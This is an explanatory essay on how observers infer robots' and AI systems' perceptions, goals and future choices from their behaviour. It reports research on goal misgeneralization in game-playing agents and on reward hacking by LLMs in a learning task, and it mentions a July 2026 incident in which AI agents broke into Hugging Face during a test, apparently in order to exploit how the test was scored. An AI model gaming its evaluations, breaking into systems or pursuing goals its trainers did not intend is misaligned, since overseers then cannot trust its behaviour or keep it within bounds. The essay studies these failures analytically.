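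Thellman and Ziemke expect the findings to apply to other robots and to real encounters. They cite a review of two decades of false-belief research, which found that people infer beliefs about equally well whether the agent is a puppet, a drawing, a person on video or a person in the room. But a child watching the Sally puppet is supposed to assume that Sally sees as people do, so this research can't show how people reason about agents with unfamiliar senses. The findings may also depend on the robot's appearance. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three robots that resembled people to different degrees, and found further evidence that appearance affects which abilities people think a robot has. People might make different mistakes about a box on wheels than about Pepper, which has a face with two large eyes.

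Wang and colleagues' more recent experiment supports the main finding with a real Pepper in the room. Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, while a person sees more than 180. With its head still, Pepper would see only about half a metre of the width of a table half a metre away. The researchers asked 41 people to assemble a toy aeroplane from parts and tools in front of the robot. For each item, participants asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves.

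Without help, 66 per cent guessed correctly, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. They were still confident, averaging 5.7 out of 7. People who misjudge a robot's senses may therefore not suspect that anything is wrong, and so won't think to ask.

Different sensors cause people to make errors when they first meet a machine, but people can reduce these errors by watching what it does. Neither set of experiments suggests that unfamiliar senses make a machine impossible to understand. However, observers learn this way only from what they happen to see, and a pedestrian who meets a self-driving car may not get a second chance to learn.

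### Crediting robots with beliefs about people

The robot beliefs discussed so far were perceptual, about things such as balls and walls. People can also think a robot has a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's beliefs or intentions. For example, they might think Pepper knows that a person is trying to trick it.

Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, tested this in an online study with 155 participants. Participants watched a video in which a person hid a ball under one of two cups, deliberately distracted a Pepper robot, and moved the ball while the robot was looking away. Nineteen per cent predicted that the robot would find the ball anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that these participants thought the robot knew what the person was up to.

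A simpler explanation for at least some of these predictions is that some participants in the online study may have thought Pepper had a camera in the back of its head, or were guessing between two cups. In the curtain experiment, 2 of the 13 usable glances also implied that the robot knew where the ball was even behind a blackout curtain, though nobody in that video was trying to deceive it.

Participants then played a bargaining game with a virtual version of the robot. Thellman and de Graaf (2023), in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report that those who had credited it with seeing through the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers. This gives the researchers' explanation some support, since it suggests that these participants did regard the robot differently, though thinking it clever in general might have had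 the same effect.

These participants did not rate the robot's ability to reason about other minds any differently. Seeing the robot actually find the ball had the opposite effect, changing people's ratings but not how they played the game. So a questionnaire about what a robot knows may be a poor guide to how people will treat it, which is a reason to measure glances and choices as well.

Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about physical things and have no working theory of mind, so people expect too much when they expect a robot to spot a trick. This won't be true of every machine. The LLMs in Payne's war games wrote at length about what their opponents believed, and engineers can use such models to control robots. So an observer has to find out whether a particular robot tracks her intentions, just as she has to find out whether it can detect glass.

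People may judge what a robot knows from the wrong cues, such as its voice and gestures. In *Behavioral Variability and Mental State Attribution*, Cimafonte, D'Errico and colleagues (2025) filmed the robot Pepper predicting where a researcher would look for a ball that someone had moved, sometimes while she was out of the room. In one version Pepper had a monotonous voice and stiff gestures, and in the other its voice and gestures were livelier. Viewers tended to think the livelier robot understood other minds better. The researchers conclude that designers should give robots expressive behaviour. But a lively voice is no evidence that a robot knows what anyone believes, so expressive behaviour could also encourage the mistakes that worry Thellman and de Graaf.

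### Showing what a machine can sense

Designers can instead show people what a machine can sense. Wang and colleagues gave participants augmented-reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view, and tried four ways of showing where Pepper's field of view ended.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 66% | 9.6 seconds |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 seconds |
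| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 seconds |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 seconds |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 seconds |

The blocks on the table worked best because they marked the limits of the robot's view among the objects, though some people needed time to work out what the blocks were for. The panels were quicker to use. They marked what the robot couldn't see, but four participants took them for beams of vision and thought the robot could see only what lay inside them.

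Wang and colleagues suspect that the deeper eye sockets helped because they let people imagine the robot's narrow view by starting from their own. One participant did something similar with the blocks on the table, using raised arms as walls to see what they would hide. Simulation can apparently work on a machine with different senses if something shows people how to adjust for the difference. Manufacturers could also build deeper sockets into a robot, so nobody would need special glasses.

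These results are promising but not conclusive. Each person made one guess per design, so the 95 per cent is 19 people out of 20. Participants always saw the panels or the table blocks last, after some practice at the task, although nobody told them whether their earlier guesses had been right. The researchers also compared each design with pure guessing, not directly with having no aid.

Displaying the robot's field of view would not help at the glass wall and might do harm. The wall stands within the area that the robot's lidar covers, so marking this area would make the onlooker more certain that the robot had detected the wall. She needs to see what the robot has registered. If it projected its map onto the floor, lighting up every square it had marked as free, she would see the light continue under the glass and know that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues describe earlier systems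 of this kind, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues that overlaid a robot's record of obstacles on its real surroundings. They point out that such systems show what a robot perceives but don't directly address how people understand the limits of its vision.

Movable eyes, like those on a car Jaguar Land Rover designed, are a simpler way to show a pedestrian that a car has detected her. The Ophthalmologist's *The Cars Have Eyes* reports that most participants in a test of such eyes felt safer and more assured when deciding whether to cross. A pedestrian's confidence would be misplaced if the eyes misrepresented what the car had detected, for example by turning towards her when the car had registered her as a lamp post.

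A robot could also put what it has detected into words. Thellman and de Graaf advise that it refer to things in a way people can identify. Unlike a list of map coordinates, "The way past the reception desk is clear" would alert someone standing by the glass wall.

A robot can also keep track of what people believe and act accordingly. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), a robot that took human desires and beliefs into account was more transparent to people and caused fewer misunderstandings. This should help when the robot knows what it can't sense. If it knows that a cup might be outside its view, for example, it can ask where the cup is. It won't help with the glass wall, because the robot has no sign that anything is missing. If it could work out that the onlooker sees a wall, it would already have a reason to stop.

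Chatbots also raise a version of the perceptual belief problem, although they may have no cameras or lidar. An LLM can answer from what it learned in training and from its context, the text and other material that the program has passed to it for that reply. Users don't normally see the whole context. Someone who attaches a 300-page contract may not know whether the model received all of it or only extracts, or whether it still has what she wrote last week. Experiments with curtains and toy aeroplanes can't show how well people judge what is in a model's context.

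She could ask the chatbot what it can see, but models don't always describe their own workings correctly, as Claude's account of its addition showed. A better test is to ask it to quote the contract's final clause, then check the quotation against her own copy. If the quotation is exact, the model very probably had that clause, but she would still have to check page 140 separately.

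## Different motivations: can a machine's goals be inferred from what it does?

When the delivery robot took the long way to the post room, the observer concluded that it had probably detected a blockage in the short corridor. The robot might instead have been avoiding dust. Dust clogs its wheels, so suppose the engineers had added eight penalty points for driving through it. A clear but dusty corridor would then have 12 points instead of 4, the same as a blocked one, and the chance of a detour would again be 92 per cent.

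The observer has never heard of the dust rule, so she doesn't consider it as an explanation. She assumes that builders have either blocked the corridor all week or not at all, and thinks both equally likely. After one detour she puts the chance of a blockage at 84 per cent, and after three at above 99 per cent, though there is no blockage. Once the builders have left and the robot has scanned the empty corridor, she gives the robot an 82 per cent chance of going that way next time, but the true chance is 8 per cent.

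Suppose she had allowed a 10 per cent chance that the robot disliked something about the corridor, and split the rest evenly between a blockage and no blockage. After three detours, she would have put the chance of a blockage at 81 per cent and the chance of a dislike at 18 per cent. She would still favour the wrong explanation, but she might go and look. More detours wouldn't help her tell the two apart, because both explanations predict them equally well. She could draw on her own experience for most of the reasons a human colleague might avoid a corridor, but a machine's penalties may include things that would never bother her.

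### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The observer has also taken for granted that the robot is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this. They wanted to know whether an AI system could work out people's preferences by watching them, but their argument applies to other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives points to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those points into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

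p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many combinations of goal and planner produce it. Suppose a robot can take either the corridor or the detour, and always takes the detour. At least three pairs fit:

| Pair | Points for the corridor | Points for the detour | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal pursued well | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the most points |
| The opposite goal pursued perversely | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the fewest points |
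| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the detour whatever the points |

Pairs like these exist for any behaviour, however complicated, and watching for longer doesn't eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent will do in every situation, and she still can't tell these pairs apart. By contrast, an observer can often tell two goals apart by watching a rational agent in enough different settings.

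Even if she can predict the robot perfectly, its goal matters as soon as something about the robot changes. Suppose the engineers install a better planner, which always takes the option with the most points. The robot that pursued its goal well will still take the detour, the perverse robot will switch to the corridor, and the robot with no goal could do either. Besides, nobody knows what a machine will do in every situation, so people use its supposed goal to predict the rest.

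When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of goal and planner. All three pairs do well on this measure, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, such as "give a point to whatever the robot does and none to anything else". No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, because anyone who has the pair can work out the behaviour from it. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so the opposite goal is always about as simple as the true one.

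They also argue that a true account of a person would be longer than any of these, because it would have to record every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument isn't a proof, and it may not hold for machines. The delivery robot's scoring rule and search might be only a few pages of code, so its true pair could be among the simplest. Even then, we couldn't identify it by its simplicity, because the false pairs would be about as short.

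Opposite goals can lead to the same action even when the agent is not as strange as a robot that always picks its worst option. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the winning hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, and calling is sensible in either case.

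Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one might discover her goal by reading the procedure she followed to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. This supports examining the machine itself, though researchers would first have to establish which of its internal states represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

### What it costs to assume competence

People often agree about what someone wants and when he has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Dennett's advice to start by treating an agent as rational supplies one such assumption. It rules out the perverse robot and the robot with no goal, and leaves the observer to choose among ordinary motives such as saving time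 or avoiding dust.

The drawback is that she will mistake some of the robot's errors for wishes. If she assumes that it knows about the glass wall and plans well, she must conclude that it wants to hit the wall. Allowing for occasional slips doesn't solve the problem. By her figures, a robot with no reason to avoid the corridor takes the detour 18 per cent of the time, so the chance of three detours in a row is only 0.6 per cent. If a software fault sends the robot the long way every morning, she will soon be sure that it has a reason. People's errors are often systematic too, and as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a method that expects random errors fails when the same error recurs.

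Observers may also start from different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. There is even less reason to expect observers to agree on which goals are reasonable for a machine.

However, people know things about machines that they don't know about each other, because people build machines. Even when engineers train a network instead of writing down its goals, they know what they rewarded. An observer can use this to ignore most other possible goals, but only if she assumes that the network learned to pursue what training rewarded.

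### A game-playing agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations that this assumption can fail. They trained agents to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

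The agent could still dodge enemies and obstacles, so it hadn't stopped working. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Going right had always led to the coin during training, so nothing in training favoured getting the coin over going right.

Nobody could have discovered this from the training levels, because an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way there. The researchers discovered it by moving the coin. They then let the agent pass through the wall to test whether its goal was to go right or to reach the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

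The agent's network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps guide learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who had inspected the critic to infer the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. So a network may not have a single goal, and the part someone inspects can mislead them about what the agent will do.

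It is also hard to guess which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though a preference for lines would have fitted its training equally well. In a third game, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

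More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a training method that led an agent to pursue the coin without new information about rewards, though the agent kept learning in the new levels.

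An observer therefore needs to know both what the reward was for and what always accompanied it in training. She can then list possible goals, such as the coin, the wall and the right-hand side, and look for a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. This makes inferring a goal from behaviour much more practical than Armstrong and Mindermann's result might suggest. But she can test only the goals she has thought of, so she could still miss something like the dust.

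Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish agents that have the wrong goal from those that have none. On a small grid, they compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square and if it were following arbitrary instructions. The calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability of having a goal for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs assumptions about which goals are likely and how agents pursue them, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The researchers also admit that it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

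### Trained to predict text

Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that LLMs first learn to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and online conversations. It adds that developers don't ultimately want a predictor, so they then train the model in other ways. According to Cook, Modig and colleagues in *What Do LLMs Want?*, developers deliberately rewarded some of a model's tendencies, such as caution and politeness, while others come from the original text without anyone intending them. So an LLM has had more than one training target, and none of them fully describes what it learned.

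Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people confuse levels when they say an LLM only "wants" to predict the next word. Evolution designed the human brain to promote survival and reproduction, and at one level the brain works by predicting what its senses will register next. But we wouldn't say that someone ordering dinner wants to predict her sensations. The comparison is a good reason not to infer an LLM's goals from its training, as the coin experiment also suggests, but it doesn't show what goals the LLM has instead, or whether it has any.

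Some philosophers would judge whether an LLM has goals by its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a system can want something without being conscious. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, say that LLMs don't want anything because they aren't sentient. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, discusses Dennett's intentional stance as one test based on behaviour.

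Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?* An observer can compare possible goals by working out what behavior each one predicts. Suppose someone types, "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" A system that wanted only to continue the text plausibly might add a second question or a forum-style joke. A chatbot normally gives advice, so a desire to help is the better explanation. However, a system that wanted to predict what a helpful assistant would write would give the same advice. To tell these two goals apart, an observer would have to find a case where they lead to different answers.

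### Stated preferences and actual choices

Some evidence suggests that LLMs have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single utility function could account for models' stated choices across many scenarios. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a model that fits one prefers the outcome with the higher number. For example, a model that prefers a cure for malaria to a new bridge, and the bridge to a free concert, should also prefer the cure to the concert. The researchers found that more capable models chose more consistently in this way, and concluded that models develop values as they become more capable.

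Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way LLMs compute the next word guarantees some inconsistency. A model will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to where it started. This limits the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found but doesn't contradict their finding. People's preferences aren't perfectly consistent either, and a rough ranking of a model's preferences would still help someone predict its choices.

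It is more worrying if the ranking doesn't influence anything else the model does. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which the quality of models' work changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful. The quality didn't change when good work would supposedly bring about an outcome the models had said they preferred. We would doubt someone who said she cared about saving lives but worked no harder when lives depended on it.

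But the models may not have "believed" that anything depended on their work. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, its author admits that such tasks are hard to make realistic without hinting at what the models should do. A model that doesn't believe an outcome is at stake would put in the same effort as one that doesn't care about it. A commenter also cites a study in which models' reports of their motivations matched their choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, but it didn't test the latest ones because of the cost, and it says that goal-like behaviour might still appear in other settings.

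*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences LLMs showed on standard tests with those inferred from their play in games where each player's payoff depended on the others. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and the environment on the tests, and more weight to their own money in the games. According to the study, different preferences can favour the same action, so even the preferences inferred from play are partly guesses.

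Some models don't state their preferences clearly enough to compare them with their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) set out to measure the gap between stated preferences and actual choices in three LLMs, but had to leave Claude out of this analysis because it stayed neutral when asked. Of the other two, Gemini's choices varied more on moral questions and on choosing a partner, while GPT was more sensitive to context in its internal reasoning.

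A model's preferences can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook and colleagues had LLMs play games in which one player divides a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits, and their dislike of inequality seemed stronger than people's usually is. But they became more interested in maximising their payoff when the researchers hid the social setting. In a more complicated task about accepting or rejecting job offers, some of the models' answers didn't fit any consistent set of preferences. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* similarly reports that a prompt can easily make models highly sycophantic. By default, they often put being informative ahead of being kind when the two conflict, as when a friend asks what you think of an awful cake.

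An observer who knows the prompt may be able to predict these changes. She has then learned something like "this model splits money equally when the question mentions other people", which covers far fewer cases than "this model wants to be fair". Someone using a company's chatbot usually can't see the company's instructions to it, so she may not know which version of its preferences she is dealing with.

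### Choosing what to learn

Most of these studies offered models a choice between outcomes. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose what to learn. They compared five LLMs with 175 people who had played an alchemist's apprentice in an earlier experiment. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions to brew and then tried to select two or four ingredients in the right order. After 144 turns, players took a surprise test on every potion. People received no extra pay for learning the recipes.

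People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. They brewed the potion correctly 40 per cent of the time while learning and 64 per cent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during learning but much worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Most of the models also repeated a potion more often than people did, and three of the five favoured whichever potion was first on the menu. An observer who imagined herself in a model's place would probably have expected it to be curious about the other potions, and would usually have been wrong.

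Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, because GPT-5 and Qwen3 seemed to exploit known recipes to get positive feedback that nobody had told them to collect. That is plausible, but the models may instead have interpreted the task as brewing as many correct potions as possible, which would be a different reading of the instructions rather than a different motive. They might also have been continuing the pattern of their earlier choices. The researchers had GPT-5 do very little reasoning in the main experiment, but its choice of potions changed little when they later asked it to think through each turn. This makes it less likely that too little reasoning explains the behavior, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

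Investigators face the same difficulty after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the agents' motive and judged that they seemed to have been motivated mainly by understanding how the test was scored.

The models in the potion experiment didn't all share one nonhuman motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, and it chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did. Molinaro and colleagues note that newer models may behave differently, but the study's conclusions held when the researchers connected GPT-5.4 directly to the online game that people had played.

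In one respect the models should be easier to predict than people, because different runs of the same model were much more alike than different people were. Watching one run therefore tells an observer more about the next run than watching one person would about another person. But it might tell her little about how the model will do on a different task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did surprisingly badly when the task was about potions, then much better when the researchers presented the same task as learning acrobatic moves. An observer who had concluded from the potions version that the model had no interest in learning would have wrongly expected it to do badly on the acrobatics version too.

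## Unfamiliar situations: how far can past behaviour predict new choices?

Suppose the observer knows the delivery robot's exact goals. The robot usually takes the short corridor to the post room, but it takes a detour when the corridor is dark. Builders who block the corridor also cut the power to its lights, so darkness and blockages have always occurred together. The robot has correctly learned that it loses 4 points by taking the corridor when it is lit, 12 when it is dark, and 7 by taking the detour. One evening the caretaker switches off the lights and records this in the robot's log. Which way will the robot go?

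The robot's choice depends on what causes the dark corridor's delay in its world model. If the cause is the builders, the robot will expect the corridor to take 4 units of time and will go that way. If the cause is the darkness, it will expect the corridor to take 12 and will take the detour. Both world models fit everything the robot has experienced and everything the observer has seen it do.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this problem extends. They assume nearly ideal conditions for the intentional stance. The observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited records of what followed each option. The agent always picks the option it expects to serve that goal best. It is also grounded, meaning it is right about what each option would lead to in the setting where people have observed it.

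Bellot and colleagues then ask what the agent will do after an intervention. An intervention sets some feature of the situation from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, as the caretaker did with the lights. The agent knows about the intervention but must work out its effects from its own world model. They call the agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one option, no matter which of the world models that fit its past behaviour the agent has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every option but one. They represent a world model as a set of equations describing how each thing depends on other things and on hidden factors, but the agent only has to act as if it used them.

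### Two world models that fit the same patients

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, A or B. Unrecorded differences, such as fitness and attitude to health, also divide the patients into five equally common kinds. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each blood pressure level. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level A.

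The table shows which treatment works for each kind of patient according to two world models, first without the second drug and then with it.

| Kind of patient | Usual level | Without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | B | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | B | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | A | Both | Both | Both |
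| 5 | B | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |

The two models give the same results for everything anyone has observed. They also give the same results for patients who were at level A anyway, because the drug changes nothing for them, but different results for the other three kinds of patient. In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so the AI will choose treatment 1. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so it will choose treatment 0.

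An observer would probably have expected treatment 1. It has worked for 60 per cent of all patients, compared with 40 per cent for treatment 0. At level A, it has worked for every patient, compared with half for treatment 0. But the observer would be assuming that patients whom the drug moves to level A will respond like patients who were already there. Whatever gave those existing patients that blood pressure may also affect how they respond to treatment, just as the builders caused both the darkness and the delay.

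### The worst case for one option and the best case for another

Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem that tells an observer when she can rule an option out. In its simplest form, she knows nothing about the particular patient. Call the condition that the intervention brings about z, and let P(z) be the share of past cases in which z already held. Any fitting world model has to agree with the record about those cases. About the rest it can claim anything, so an option's success rate after the intervention lies between two limits:

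worst case = P(z and success)

best case = P(z and success) + 1 − P(z)

The observer can rule out an option if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. If no option can be ruled out this way, there are always two world models that fit the record of past behaviour but lead to different choices, so better analysis of the same record would not help predict the choice.

Level A held for 40 per cent of the patients. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients, so its success rate with the drug could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its rate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Treatment 1's guaranteed lead over treatment 0 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the AI might believe treatment 1 is 40 percentage points worse. Treatment 0's guaranteed lead over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either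 treatment.

The theorem gives a firm prediction when the new condition was common in the past. Suppose z held in 90 per cent of past cases, and within those cases one treatment worked 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The better treatment's worst case is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other's best case is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, so the AI will not choose it. With the same success rates but a rarer condition, the prediction weakens and then fails:

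| Share of past cases in which z held | Worst case for the better treatment | Best case for the other | Can the observer rule the other out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | No |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | No |

Even if one treatment always worked under the condition and the other never did, the observer could rule out the second only if the condition had held in more than half of past cases. Level A held in 40 per cent of them, so no results at that level could have made the medical AI predictable. A longer record of similar patients would not have helped either, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

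The theorem is about guarantees, so it is less damaging to the intentional stance than it sounds. It covers every world model that fits the behaviour, however contrived, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation that their bounds don't show which models are more probable. An observer who thinks it four times as likely that the robot blames the builders as that it blames the darkness can still give the corridor an 80 per cent chance. But that figure comes from what she already believed about how such robots learn, not from the robot's behaviour, and if she is wrong, she can't discover the mistake from the record.

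### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems won't meet all these assumptions, so Bellot and colleagues also calculate results for the medical example when some of the assumptions fail. A figure of −1 means that the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour.

| What the observer can assume | Guaranteed lead of treatment 1 | Guaranteed lead of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right about past patients and knows what the drug does to blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
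| Its beliefs about past patients may be up to 10 points out | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its new patients are older and 90% are at level A, but nobody knows why | −0.55 | −1 |
| It knows only that something about blood pressure will change | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any agent and any record. If an agent learns that part of its situation will change but not how it will change, its past behaviour can't rule out anything. The figures for older patients may be too pessimistic, because the method behind them doesn't always find the tightest limits.

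An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. The observer can then predict its choice only when one option leads by more than the smallest difference the agent reliably acts on. In the case where the condition held 90 per cent of the time, the better treatment leads by at least 0.44, so the prediction would hold even if the agent missed fairly large differences.

Predictions improve if the observer knows more about the situation. Suppose she knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI knew this too. Patients on the drug would then respond like those already at level A, and she could confidently predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the range.

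It also helps to watch the agent in more settings, particularly if people have already intervened in some of them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that produces its data. So if the medical AI had chosen well under many different interventions, the observer could assume that its world model was roughly true. She could then predict its choice if she knew what the drug really does. But she could assume this only because she had seen the AI cope with changes, and she lacks that evidence when a situation is new.

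### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

People often want to know what a machine intended as well as what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues apply their method to two questions about intent, and their answer about fairness is discouraging. They count an AI as intending to be fair to a person if, under its own world model, the same decision would have had the same expected payoff had that person belonged to another group.

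Suppose that a lending program's loans to women with a certain income pay off 70 per cent of the time. Nobody can observe how often the loans would have paid off if those same women had been men, so the program could believe the rate would have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which is between 70 points lower and 30 points higher. This range always includes zero difference, so the program's behaviour can never show that it meant to be unfair. The range is also always 100 points wide, so the program's behaviour can't show that it is even close to fair in this sense.

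Fairness can also be defined by whether the AI believes that someone's group directly affects the outcome when everything else about her stays the same. Observing the AI's behaviour can put limits on the size of this believed effect, but here too the limits always include zero. A regulator could still test what the program does by changing one fact at a time, as with the parole scores, and what the program does may matter more to a rejected applicant than what it believes.

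Behaviour reveals more about harm. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient who doesn't recover with it but would have recovered with the default treatment. Their printed formula seems to contain a slip, because it would count a treatment as harming everyone when both treatments always work. The correct limits follow from the definition. If treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and the default for 40 per cent, these overall rates allow the AI to believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients. If the rates are 95 and 40 per cent, the AI can believe that it harms at most 5 per cent.

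### Predicting people in new situations

The theorem would apply just as well to a human doctor who had treated the same patients and knew the same success rates. Her colleagues couldn't tell from her prescriptions alone what she would give a patient on the second drug. So the theorem gives no reason to think that humans can understand other people but not machines.

A defender of that view can reply that the doctor's colleagues know more about her than what she has prescribed. They went to similar medical schools and know roughly what she learned about blood pressure, so they can rule out some world models that fit her record but that no doctor would hold. This reply uses the premise about shared make-up better than the original argument did. Similarity between people can narrow the candidate models even when nobody has seen the person in a similar situation.

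Some evidence suggests that people vary in only a few ways that matter. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described players of economic games by up to five traits, such as trust and risk aversion, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave an LLM profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", asked it to play, and looked for the profile whose choices came closest to each person's. For 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, they fitted a profile to all but one of the person's games and used it to predict what the person did in the remaining game.

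Jackson and colleagues compared the predictions with those of programs that had learned from play in the missing game itself, and by that standard they were good for almost everyone. Although the method allowed more than a thousand profiles, the best-fitting ones fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. So a few games revealed a good deal about how someone would play another. But these were all classic games, which an LLM has probably read a great deal about, so the study doesn't show that people are predictable in unprecedented situations. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't prove that the traits are people's real motives.

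The kind of model an observer uses also seems to matter. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, predicted the guaranteed sum that people would value as much as a gamble. Black-box programs did better than standard economic models on data from the same setting, but the economic models carried over better to new settings. This is encouraging for explaining actions by beliefs and goals, since economic models do something similar, while the black-box programs are more like the caretaker who knows only what the robot usually does. However, this is one application, and the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says more work is needed to establish how broadly the result holds.

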